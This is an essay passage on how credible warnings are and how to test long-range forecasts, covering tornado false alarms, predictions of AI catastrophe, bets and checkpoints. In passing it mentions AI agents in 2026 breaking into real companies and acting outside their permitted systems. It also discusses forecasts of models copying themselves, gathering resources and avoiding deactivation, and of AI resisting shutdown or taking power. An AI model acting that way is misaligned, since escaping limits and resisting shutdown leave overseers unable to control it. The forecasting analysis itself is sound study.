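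Probabilities can also discourage people from taking worthwhile precautions. In LeClerc's earlier experiments, the chance of freezing on some nights was about 17% to 23%, just high enough to justify salting. On those nights, students who saw the probability salted less often than students who saw only a forecast temperature. A forecaster who thinks that a 5% chance of catastrophe justifies an expensive precaution may face the same problem, because stating the figure may lead people to trust her more but make them less likely to take the precaution.

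### Tornadoes and hurricanes

Outside the laboratory, researchers have learned most from tornado warnings in the United States, about three quarters of which are false alarms. In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, the economists Kevin Simmons and Dan Sutter compared casualties in places with different false-alarm rates. They found that a high local rate made deaths and injuries 29% to 40% more likely, according to *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect* (Trainor, Nagele and colleagues, 2015). That would be a large effect, but casualty records don't show whether the victims had ignored a warning.

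Trainor and colleagues surveyed people within a month of severe weather in their area and asked what they had done. The odds that people had protected themselves were about 18% lower in counties where the false-alarm rate was ten percentage points higher. Trainor and colleagues urge caution about this result, partly because the simple correlations were very weak. Nearly two thirds of people also rated the frequency of false alarms in their area at 1 or 2 out of 10, although the official rate was above 50% in most areas. It is unclear how false alarms could have made residents complacent if they hadn't noticed them, so some other difference between the counties may explain the result.

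Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, found that a county's actual false-alarm rate did not predict whether people protected themselves. People who believed false alarms were common were more likely to take shelter, the opposite of a cry-wolf effect. The paper draws on four surveys with 4,162 respondents in the southeastern United States, so a small sample does not obviously explain why its findings conflict with those of the other studies.

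The evidence on hurricanes is also mixed. LeClerc cites a 1991 analysis suggesting that most people who evacuate unnecessarily will evacuate again in a later emergency, and Trainor and colleagues cite a 1998 study that found no cry-wolf effect. But LeClerc also reports that earlier false alarms are often among people's reasons for staying home. Some residents instead say they ignore official orders because the orders don't take their circumstances into account.

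Forecasters can reduce false alarms only by improving their methods or by warning less often. The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice* reports that American forecasters have raised their threshold for a warning, and that they now miss more tornadoes and give people less time to take cover. Simmons sees merit in the change because of his findings on casualties. If Lim and colleagues are right, the change has made people less safe without any benefit.

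The studies of tornadoes and hurricanes disagree about whether the cry-wolf effect exists, but none of them suggests that people stop listening after one or two false alarms. If they did, hardly anyone would still take shelter when three out of four warnings are false. Students gave up sooner in one of LeClerc's earlier salting experiments, where almost 60% of the aid's recommendations to salt were false alarms. On average, they followed its advice for only three nights before abandoning it. But they risked very little by ignoring the aid, whereas ignoring a tornado warning can be fatal.

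### Dangers that have never happened

People may tolerate false tornado warnings because a quarter of the warnings are followed by real tornadoes. Someone who warns of human extinction has no earlier correct warning to point to. Experience also makes rare dangers seem less likely than they are. LeClerc cites research in which people who learned about a risk through repeated experience judged it less likely than people who had only read a description of it. People who have used AI every day for years without harm have had this kind of experience.

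The closest study of such warnings is about climate change. Rode and Fischbeck (2021), in *Apocalypse now?*, point out that people observe apocalyptic forecasts only when they fail. According to Michie (2021), in *The risks of communicating extreme climate forecasts*, they collected 79 predictions of climate catastrophe going back to the first Earth Day in 1970. By the end of 2020, 48 of the predicted dates had passed, and all 48 predictions were wrong. Many were made with no stated uncertainty about the date.

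The higher the probabilities the forecasters had in mind, the worse the 48 failures reflect on them. If each prediction had a 2% chance of coming true, independently of the others, there was a 38% chance that all 48 would fail. At 10% each, the chance was 0.6%, and at 50% it was practically zero. A forecaster who names a year without a probability invites readers to assume that she is nearly certain, and they will judge her by that harsher standard.

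Rode and Fischbeck also found that forecasts that mentioned uncertainty were less visible online, and that scientists mentioned it far more often than other people did. The public therefore hears most from the least careful forecasters, and may blame the careful ones when the dates pass. Rode and Fischbeck advise scientists to earn trust with smaller predictions that people can check sooner. This advice is sensible, but the study measured how visible the forecasts were, not how much trust people lost when the forecasts failed.

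The experiments and the tornado studies measured how people respond to frequent warnings about familiar dangers. Rode and Fischbeck studied warnings more like those about AI catastrophe, but did not measure how people responded. We therefore cannot tell from this research how much trust a forecaster of AI catastrophe would lose if her predicted date passed.

### Have AI safety advocates cried wolf?

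In 2023, soon after well-known AI scientists and company heads publicly warned of extinction, a researcher who shared their concern suggested that the warnings had succeeded too early. The researcher thought AI able to cause extinction was probably more than ten years away. In that case, by 2028 the public would have seen many benefits from AI and only limited harms. The alarm of 2023 would look silly, and the politicians who had responded to it would be embarrassed, just as the real danger approached. The researcher advised colleagues to say clearly that nobody knew when the danger would arrive, and to cooperate with people working on AI's present harms, who might well appear to have been right.

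One reader replied that AI would be doing such impressive things by 2033 that few people would think the warnings foolish, even if transformative AI was still decades away. The researcher accepted that this was at least plausible. Another reader expected that if impressive systems brought benefits and seemed harmless, people would instead say that the "doomers" (a mocking name for those who expect an AI catastrophe) had slowed down something wonderful for no reason.

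By the end of 2024, the accusation was common. Kevin Roose, a *New York Times* columnist, said that people were starting to discount the warnings because companies kept releasing systems that did not end the world. Soon afterwards, an AI safety advocate looked for the failed predictions. None of the published accusations the advocate had collected cited one. The advocate then asked on Twitter for any specific prediction of an AI catastrophe that had since proved false, and judged that none of the replies contained one. The advocate acknowledged that this was a weak test, because fewer than 10,000 people saw the request and the advocate's followers were mostly sympathetic.

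The replies did include some overreactions. According to one reply, a protest group had demanded that companies delete every model trained with more than a certain amount of computing power, though harmless models had already passed that level. A policy organisation had proposed strict controls starting at the same level. People also brought up GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI temporarily withheld in 2019, although the company's stated worry had been misuse such as misinformation.

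The advocate argued that proposing a rule is different from predicting a disaster. This is correct under the warning rule, because a precaution can be worthwhile even when the disaster is very unlikely. But an audience that hears only the proposal can't tell whether the people proposing it think the chance of disaster is 2% or 90%. The term "false alarm" is also ambiguous. When Trainor and colleagues asked people to define it, 41% described a reasonable warning about something that then failed to happen, and 35% described a warning given without good cause. Two listeners could therefore agree about everything AI safety advocates said and still disagree about whether they had raised a false alarm.

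The advocate also conceded that if AI capable of taking power from humanity did not appear within ten years at most, it would be fair to say that the movement had cried wolf. In the meantime, the advocate recommended stressing uncertainty about dates. A commenter objected that politicians don't act urgently on hedged statements, and that only technical experts would hold overconfidence against the speaker. The road-salting experiments partly support both views, since stating a probability raised trust overall but reduced action when the probability was low.

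Neither side of this argument measured trust. Roose described a loss of trust without giving figures, and the advocate counted failed predictions, which might not be what people react to. No one appears to have published a study measuring the same people's trust in AI forecasters before and after a predicted date.

### Officials who declared the forecasts wrong

In August 2025, after OpenAI released GPT-5 to a mixed reception, David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, wrote on X that "the Doomer narratives were wrong". He said they had predicted that one model would rapidly improve itself and leave all others behind, but the leading models performed about equally well and companies kept overtaking one another. Sriram Krishnan, who advised the White House on AI policy, called the idea of imminent AGI a harmful distraction and said that events had effectively proved it wrong.

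Sacks was right about the competition, and it counted against anyone who had expected one company to be far ahead by then. But the best-known forecast of rapid self-improvement, *AI 2027*, placed it in 2027. If a theory implied a 3% chance of such a takeoff by August 2025, the lack of a takeoff by then should have reduced the odds in favour of the theory by only 3%. Close competition is also poor evidence of safety, because companies that fear being overtaken may take fewer precautions. METR's report on Anthropic has since made it much harder to call the forecasts of acceleration disproved, although it did not show that one company had left all the others behind.

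In *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argues that people who announced imminent AGI in order to slow AI down have sped it up. By saying that language models would soon change the world, they gave AI companies free publicity and helped persuade the White House that the technology was vital to the nation. Marcus suggests this is partly why Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth reacted so aggressively when Anthropic resisted letting the military use its AI for mass surveillance and for drones without human control. Marcus also fears that people will ignore the warnings when true AGI arrives.

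Marcus quotes the writer Casey Mock, who says that the doomers' predictions have been wrong "nearly without exception". Neither of them lists the predictions, and the record described earlier contains large errors in both directions, including underestimates by people who expected fast progress. Marcus's own claims need the same scrutiny. In the summer of 2025 he wrote that timelines of two to three years were implausible, and that it defied belief to expect a solution to every weakness of language models within 24 to 36 months. That period ends in the summer of 2028, so it is too early to say whether he or the forecasters he criticises are right.

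Marcus offers no measurement to support his main charge. He would need to show that officials would have wanted the technology less without the warnings, even though the companies' revenue, their lobbyists and worries about China may also have made officials want it. But his charge depends on a difference that talk of credibility tends to hide, since officials can believe a forecaster when she says AI will be powerful and not when she says it will be dangerous. If Marcus is right, officials believed the doomers too much about AI's power and too little about its danger.

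### The calls to slow down in 2026

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, called for AI companies to coordinate on the pace of development and to let outside evaluators work inside them. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that "we need to pace the frontier", and Elon Musk posted that "Dario is right", according to the news agency ANI. NDTV reported that an Anthropic researcher had resigned earlier that month and warned that AI could kill everyone. But ETV Bharat reported that Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, saw no need for the whole industry to slow down, although Meta had delayed a model of its own over safety concerns.

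Governments responded in different ways. Axios reported that President Trump rejected guardrails, but that the United States and China agreed to set up a dialogue about AI. At the end of the month, Trump and six technology companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls and outside audits, according to the Associated Press. In Britain, the government published an update on its AI plans that listed no bill on the most advanced systems. A week later, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a comprehensive AI law.

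These events count against the claim that missed dates and false alarms had left the warnings without influence. If nobody still took the danger seriously, the heads of rival companies would have had little reason to endorse a slowdown in public, and presidents little reason to discuss it. But the events are weak evidence that people still trusted the earlier warnings, because AI agents had broken into real companies that summer, which could have alarmed everyone even without those warnings. The same warnings also influenced some company heads much more than they influenced Trump.

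They also don't refute the researcher who, in 2023, feared a backlash. That prediction was for a world where AI brought both benefits and limited harms for more than a decade, and progress since then has been faster than in that scenario. If progress slowed now, the backlash could still come.

### Warnings from people who may profit

A company that says its product could transform or destroy the world is also saying that the product is powerful, which may attract investors. Tom's Guide reported that Hassabis has acknowledged choosing urgent language for effect. The advocate who looked for failed predictions doubts that marketing explains much, because telling customers that a product might kill them is a strange way to sell it. The advocate's historical example is Thomas Edison, who sold direct current and campaigned in the 1880s and 1890s to make people afraid of alternating current, his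 rival's system. AI companies, by contrast, warn about their own products. But a call for everyone to slow down can help whichever company is ahead when the slowdown begins.

Listeners can assess a company's warning without settling what its motives are, by asking how much more likely the company would be to give the warning if the danger were real than if it were not. Suppose a company would issue a general warning 90% of the time if its AI were dangerous and 60% of the time if it were safe, because the publicity is useful either way. The warning then multiplies the odds of danger by only 1.5. If the company would cancel a profitable product half the time if the product were dangerous and 5% of the time if it were safe, a cancellation multiplies the odds by ten.

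By this standard, OpenAI's decision in September 2026 to shelve a planned model after internal safety tests, reported by Reuters, is stronger evidence than Altman's agreement that the industry should go slower. It would be weaker evidence if the company also had commercial reasons to hold the model back. According to NDTV, the researcher who resigned from Anthropic left before his shares in the company had vested. Giving up money is good evidence that he believed his warning, but much weaker evidence that the warning was true, since Charles Laughead lost his job over a predicted flood that never came.

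### Forecasts that were too late

A forecast of AGI by 2027 will visibly fail on 1 January 2028 if AGI hasn't arrived. Before 2050, a forecast of AGI in 2050 can visibly fail only if AGI arrives early, so people who predict late dates can look sensible for decades even if they are wrong. But predicting a date that is too late may do more damage than predicting one that is too early. In this section's first example, a missed disaster was 50 times as harmful as a needless precaution.

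Yudkowsky has repeatedly said that people who believed in timelines around 2050 were fools. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy published a long report with a median of about 2050 for transformative AI. If such AI arrives in the next few years, anyone who relied on that median will have lost time they could have spent preparing.

One critic replied that people can be wrong in both directions, and that Cotra will deserve some credit for resisting Anthropic's forecast and *AI 2027* if they turn out to be much too early. The critic also objected to Yudkowsky's claim that he had only ever said he didn't know the date. Yudkowsky had made a bet with the economist Bryan Caplan about 2030, and had once suggested on Twitter that young children might not live to see kindergarten. The critic took the bet and the tweet to imply a median between 2028 and 2030. If AI able to destroy humanity arrived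 after 2037, which the critic thought about as likely as not, Yudkowsky's implied forecast would be less accurate than Cotra's explicit one.

Yudkowsky thought that the title *AI 2027* sacrificed future credibility for attention. Kokotajlo answered that the group would probably have changed it if Yudkowsky had complained before publication. Kokotajlo himself had argued for a time for an undated title, "What Superintelligence Looks Like". Another participant doubted that the title mattered much. In this participant's view, few people will hold the year against the group if AI progress by the end of 2027 is plainly extraordinary, and if it isn't, calling the scenario "AI 2029" would not have saved its reputation.

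A listener trying to settle the dispute between Cotra and Yudkowsky can score her forecasts more easily than his, because she published probabilities for a range of years and announced in 2022 that her median had moved to about 2040. The listener would have to guess Yudkowsky's probabilities before scoring them.

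## Checkpoints, bets and other tests for long forecasts

People who believe a forecast of AGI in 2050, or have to decide whether to trust it, can set up tests that give results much sooner. One such test is a checkpoint, a date or observation chosen in advance for reviewing a belief or plan.

### A proposal for January 2028

In *Consider chilling out in 2028*, the mid-2025 post on fear and burnout, Valentine proposed a checkpoint for people who expect an AI catastrophe. If 2028 came and the situation felt "basically like it does today", they should seriously reconsider their focus on doom. Valentine compared this to a stop-loss order, which tells a broker to sell a share once its price falls to a set level. Investors place the order in advance because they expect to find excuses not to sell when the price falls. Valentine expected people in AI safety to make similar excuses in 2028, saying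 that AGI had taken a little longer but was just around the corner.

A stop-loss order is set at an exact price, but Valentine admitted to having no precise definition of "basically like it does today". Readers also objected to the 2028 date. One said that most people they knew with short timelines thought 2032 to 2037 was the most likely period, so the plan made no sense on about 80% of the forecasts that people had registered. Another preferred 2032 or 2034, because growth in computing power would probably slow by about 2030 if transformative AI had not arrived. A reader who thought AGI was about one breakthrough away called 2028 a terrible year for changing one's mind, because a world heading for catastrophe and one where AI fizzles out would look much the same for the next few years.

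One reply said it would be reassuring if algorithmic progress slowed even as companies used increasingly capable coding AI everywhere, because AI would then probably be slow to improve itself. METR's report on Anthropic suggests that the opposite has happened since.

Valentine answered that the checkpoint was meant to test whether people's fear came from emotional distress, not when AGI would arrive. If it did, forecasters would tend to keep choosing dates that were too early. Valentine thought this would be a slow and noisy test. Lifland's record so far shows the opposite pattern, because his median for AGI is now decades earlier than it was in 2021, but one forecaster's record is weak evidence about everyone else's motives.

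### What makes a checkpoint informative

A checkpoint can separate two views only if people who hold them assign different probabilities to what will be observed. For example, a listener might think it equally likely that AI research is accelerating or will soon level off. Her checkpoint could be whether independent evaluators find, by the end of 2027, that at least two companies have doubled their pace of progress since 2025. People who think research is accelerating might give this a 70% chance, while people who think it will level off might give it 20%.

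If the evaluators find the doubling, her confidence in acceleration should rise to 0.35 / (0.35 + 0.10), or 78%. If they don't, it should fall to 0.15 / (0.15 + 0.40), or 27%. The table compares this indicator with two worse ones.

| Possible event by the end of 2027 | Chance if accelerating | Chance if levelling off | Her confidence in acceleration if it happens | Her confidence if it doesn't | Average change |
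|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators find that two companies have doubled their pace | 70% | 20% | 78% | 27% | 25 points |
| A new model sets a benchmark record | 98% | 95% | 51% | 29% | 1.5 points |
| AI does most paid work | 3% | 0.01% | 99.7% | 49% | 1.5 points |

A new benchmark record is nearly certain on either view, so she would learn almost nothing from seeing one. AI doing most paid work would show which view is right, but it is so unlikely by 2027 that she can't expect to learn much by waiting for it.

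The average change has a simple formula. Let c be her confidence in one view, and let a and b be the chances that the two views give to the event. The overall chance of the event is P = ca + (1 − c)b, and if it happens, her confidence becomes ca/P. The change, multiplied by the chance that it occurs, is ca − cP, which equals c(1 − c)(a − b). By conservation of expected evidence, the change if the event doesn't happen contributes the same amount in the other direction. So:

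average change = 2 × c × (1 − c) × (difference between a and b)

January 2028 is a weak checkpoint for most of the forecasts people held in 2025. Even the forecaster in the first table, who has a fairly short timeline, gave a 90% chance that 2027 would end without transformative AI. If it does, a listener who trusted the forecaster and a firm sceptic equally should lower their confidence in the forecaster only from 50% to 47%. If there is still no transformative AI at the end of 2031, that confidence should be 31%.

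The date has since become a better test of some people. In November 2026 Lifland and colleagues expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027. If they give it an even chance of arriving by the end of that year and a sceptic gives it almost none, a listener who is 50% confident in them should drop to about 33% if it hasn't arrived by January 2028. Because their forecast assumes no deliberate slowdown, they would also need to say now how long a pause would void the test.

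### Looking for questions that divide people

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, reports an attempt by sceptics and concerned experts to find such indicators for AI catastrophe together. In this adversarial collaboration, which ran for eight weeks in April and May 2023, the two sides tried to agree beforehand on what evidence would change their minds. The 11 sceptics were nine "superforecasters", who have excellent records on short-term questions, and two experts. The 11 concerned participants were AI safety researchers and other researchers who knew the field. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the study, helped choose them.

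The participants forecast whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning either human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. The typical sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, while the typical concerned participant spent 31 hours. Every two weeks, each person had a call with someone from the other side, and the two tried to summarise each other's views. By the end, each group could describe the other's arguments well.

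Both groups' estimates still barely moved, with the sceptics' median going from 0.10% to 0.12% and the concerned group's from 25% to 20%. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised them, but three of the six said this was because politicians and the public had begun to take AI risk seriously after GPT-4 came out. Little movement may be normal for this method. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* surveyed scholars who had taken part in such projects. About 34% reported that beliefs had shifted, 24% reported no shift, and 41% said it was complicated.

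Participants and researchers produced about 250 ideas for dividing questions, and the groups made quick forecasts on 33 of them. One of the best was whether METR or a similar evaluator would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading AI models could plan how to copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid deactivation outside the laboratory. The median concerned participant gave this a 25% chance and the median sceptic 1%. If it happened, the median sceptic would raise their estimate of the chance of catastrophe tenfold, to 1%. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that learning the answer would, on average, narrow the gap between the estimates of a typical sceptic and a typical concerned participant from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5.

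The gap closes so little partly because, by the formula above, someone who gives catastrophe a 0.1% chance can expect to move by at most 0.2 percentage points on average, even if a perfect oracle told her the answer. The two groups also wanted different evidence. The concerned participants would learn most if three of five named alignment researchers halved their estimates of the risk, which would lower the concerned group's median from 25% to 6%. The sceptics would ignore this but take notice if superforecasters as a group became more worried.

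Rosenberg and colleagues think people probably treat a change of mind among trusted peers as a sign of new evidence. That is reasonable, but it makes a poor checkpoint for a whole group, because nobody will change their mind if everyone waits for the others.

Several often-debated questions made no difference to the typical member of either group. These included whether the American economy would average 4% annual growth until 2030 and whether the government would require tests of AI systems before release. Evidence of rapid change may therefore do little to settle an argument about catastrophe.

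The groups agreed more about the distant future, and their dispute over whether AI is dangerous is partly about timing. In Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk*, the sceptics' median estimate of the chance of a severe outcome from AI within a thousand years was 30%, and the concerned group's was 40%. Severe outcomes included extinction, a large fall in population and very low well-being. But the concerned group expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, while the sceptics expected this in 2450.

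Most of the questions will not resolve until 2030. The break-ins of 2026 are relevant to the question about METR, because AI agents acted outside the systems where they were supposed to stay. The break-ins don't resolve it, since an evaluator would have to find all three abilities.

### Betting on the end of the world

A bet gives a forecaster something to lose, but someone who bets on human extinction cannot collect after winning. The optimist therefore has to pay first, and the pessimist repays a larger sum if humanity survives.

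*Another End-of-the-World Bet* (Caplan, 2017) sets out the best-known bet of this kind, on terms that Yudkowsky wrote. Caplan paid Yudkowsky $100, and Yudkowsky owes him $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI with the wrong goals has not ended the world before 1 January 2030. Under the main test, the world has not ended if biological humans are still "running around on the surface of the Earth". Yudkowsky would lose the bet if AI had taken permanent control but left people alive, although many catastrophe forecasts include that outcome.

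In effect, Yudkowsky took out a 13-year loan at 5.5% a year above inflation, which he need not repay if humanity goes extinct first. The lowest probability of extinction at which he would accept these terms depends on how much he prefers money now to money later for other reasons.

| Yearly discount on later money, apart from extinction | Chance of extinction by 2030 at which he breaks even |
|---|---|
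| 0% | 50% |
| 3% | 27% |
| 5% | 6% |

The critic who took this bet as a sign that Yudkowsky's median was around 2030 was in effect assuming that Yudkowsky did not discount future money. A bank loan also needs no repayment after extinction, so a pessimist who can borrow at less than 5.5% above inflation would do better with a bank loan than with this bet. Caplan's side of the bet reveals no more about his beliefs, because if his alternative was a safe bond paying 2% above inflation, the bet was worth taking even if he put the chance of extinction at 35%, provided he trusted Yudkowsky to pay.

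Greg Colbourn, who also expects a catastrophe, later accepted the same terms for $250. He too must pay back double by 2030, but over fewer years, so his loan is more expensive and is stronger evidence of what he believes. He also made a larger bet, described in *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 k€ that AI will not kill us*. His opponent paid him €10,000, betting that AI would not kill everyone by the end of 2027. Colbourn thought AGI was at most five years away and had about a 90% chance of leading to doom. His opponent put the risk of extinction at one in ten million a year.

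Even a stake like this is weak evidence of the probability a bettor has in mind, though it is good evidence that he is sincere. In the comments on *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 k€ that AI will not kill us*, a reader asked whether part of the bet's value lay in starting a discussion and defending a radical idea in public. Colbourn agreed, and said a smaller sum would not have the same impact. He also planned to give the money to PauseAI, so he had reason to want it early.

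Bets on rapid change work better because both sides expect to live long enough to collect. *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) describes one made in August 2026. The philosopher William MacAskill and two others staked $60,000 that American output per person, adjusted for inflation, will grow by at least 15% in a single year by the end of 2033. The economist Benjamin Moll and one other person staked $240,000 that it won't. The terms measure growth from the previous peak, so a recovery from a deep recession doesn't count.

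At these odds, the fast-growth side breaks even on average if fast growth has a 20% chance of happening. But if they win, they will probably be living in a much richer country, where an extra dollar matters less. If winnings were worth half as much to them in that world, they would need at least a one-in-three chance to break even. Like interest rates, the odds people will accept depend on how much they expect to value money after AI arrives.

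### A sceptic's predictions for 2027

Publishing predictions is free and lets anyone check them. Lunt (2025) listed more than twenty in *My AI Predictions for 2027*, a reply to *AI 2027*, and wanted a public record because gloating later wouldn't count without one. Lunt thinks large language models are good at recall and step-by-step logic but bad at the unconscious searching that produces new ideas, and that they will need a different design to improve much further.

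By late 2026 the results were mixed.

| Lunt's prediction for the end of 2027 | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| People broadly acknowledge that language models are reaching a plateau | Far off course, since the main dispute is about how much progress has sped up |
| AI is not meaningfully improving itself | In doubt after METR's report on Anthropic, most of whose best evidence is secret |
| AI does not substantially speed up software projects | Disputed, with estimates for programmers ranging from almost no gain to twelvefold |
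| AI stays on task much longer, especially when the task is simple and well specified | Already true |
| AI does not fully automate AI research | Holding, since OpenAI reports that humans remain central |
| No government committee with real power discusses slowing AI | Apparently holding in the United States, where the companies' accord is voluntary |
| Nothing "particularly scary" happens | Depends on whether AI agents breaking into real companies counts |

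The prediction of a plateau is the most important, because it follows directly from Lunt's theory and *AI 2027* implied the opposite. That prediction will fail unless the trend reverses sharply in 2027. Lunt was right about simple, well-specified tasks, but that success proves less, because forecasters of rapid change also expected AI to work alone for longer. They differed from Lunt mainly over whether this would extend to difficult research.

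Most of the other predictions are that something won't happen by the end of 2027, so they can fail at any time but can't be confirmed until then. Lunt also gave no probabilities, so nobody can say how much a few failures should count against the theory. Lunt still expects AI to become a major problem eventually, and compares a later date to learning that a gunman will shoot you in 15 minutes instead of 5.

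### How tests go wrong

Opponents can agree on a test and still disagree about its result. Lunt predicted no "important" scientific breakthroughs by AI "except by accident", and a determined defender of that prediction could use either qualifier to dismiss almost any discovery. One reader of Rosenberg and colleagues' study asked what avoiding deactivation meant in the question about METR. An AI system might only have to start new copies of itself, or it might have to break into secure computing clusters, a task that would take a team of human engineers.

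People can also interpret a question differently depending on the views it is supposed to test. Rosenberg and colleagues point out that someone who fears AI may read "Will an AI resist being shut down?" and picture a system defying governments, while a sceptic may picture an incident that meets the wording only on a technicality. They would then report different updates partly because they were imagining different events.

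One solution is to let a trusted person decide. In *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky*, Caplan describes a bet that Karnofsky wins if AI changes the world economy dramatically, for better or worse, by the end of 2044. Caplan judges whether such a change is plausible, whatever the official statistics show. This avoids a quarrel over faulty data, but it works only because Karnofsky trusts Caplan to admit losing $5,000.

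Benchmarks stop being useful once AI does well on them. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, superforecasters expected AI to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and experts expected 2030. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal scores in July 2025, which counted against both groups, but more heavily against the superforecasters. Everyone now expects AI to do well on such problems, so the difference in the formula is close to zero and nobody would learn anything from another gold medal. People who want to keep testing a long forecast have to replace their indicators every few years and agree on the new ones before seeing the results.

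A forecast can also change what it predicts. Valentine foresaw that if *AI 2027* didn't come true, people could say that its popularity had prevented the outcome and that they should therefore carry on as before. The three participants who became less worried because governments had responded show that this isn't always an excuse. As with Y2K, it helps if the forecaster wrote down beforehand what she expected with and without such a response. Opponents could also bet on the response, such as whether the United States will halt the building of data centres before 2030. Either side could collect if it won, but the bet would mostly test their knowledge of politics.

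Scoring favours questions that close soon. A forecaster who answers 100 one-year questions every year has 500 results after five years, while a forecast about 2100 will probably not be scored in her lifetime. If she wants a good reputation, she has reason to spend her time on short questions. Superforecasters earned their reputations on such questions. In one large competition the average question was open for 214 days, and Rosenberg and colleagues note that most research on such forecasts covers periods of up to two years.

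Nobody knows how far that skill extends to events decades away. When the adversarial collaboration's questions resolve in 2030, one side may turn out to have understood the intervening years much better than the other. The Forecasting Research Institute leaves open how much more people should then trust that side about 2100. That will depend on whether that side's predictions came from the same reasoning as its view of the danger. Someone who correctly predicted how well AI would write software may still know very little about whether humans could control a system more capable than they are.
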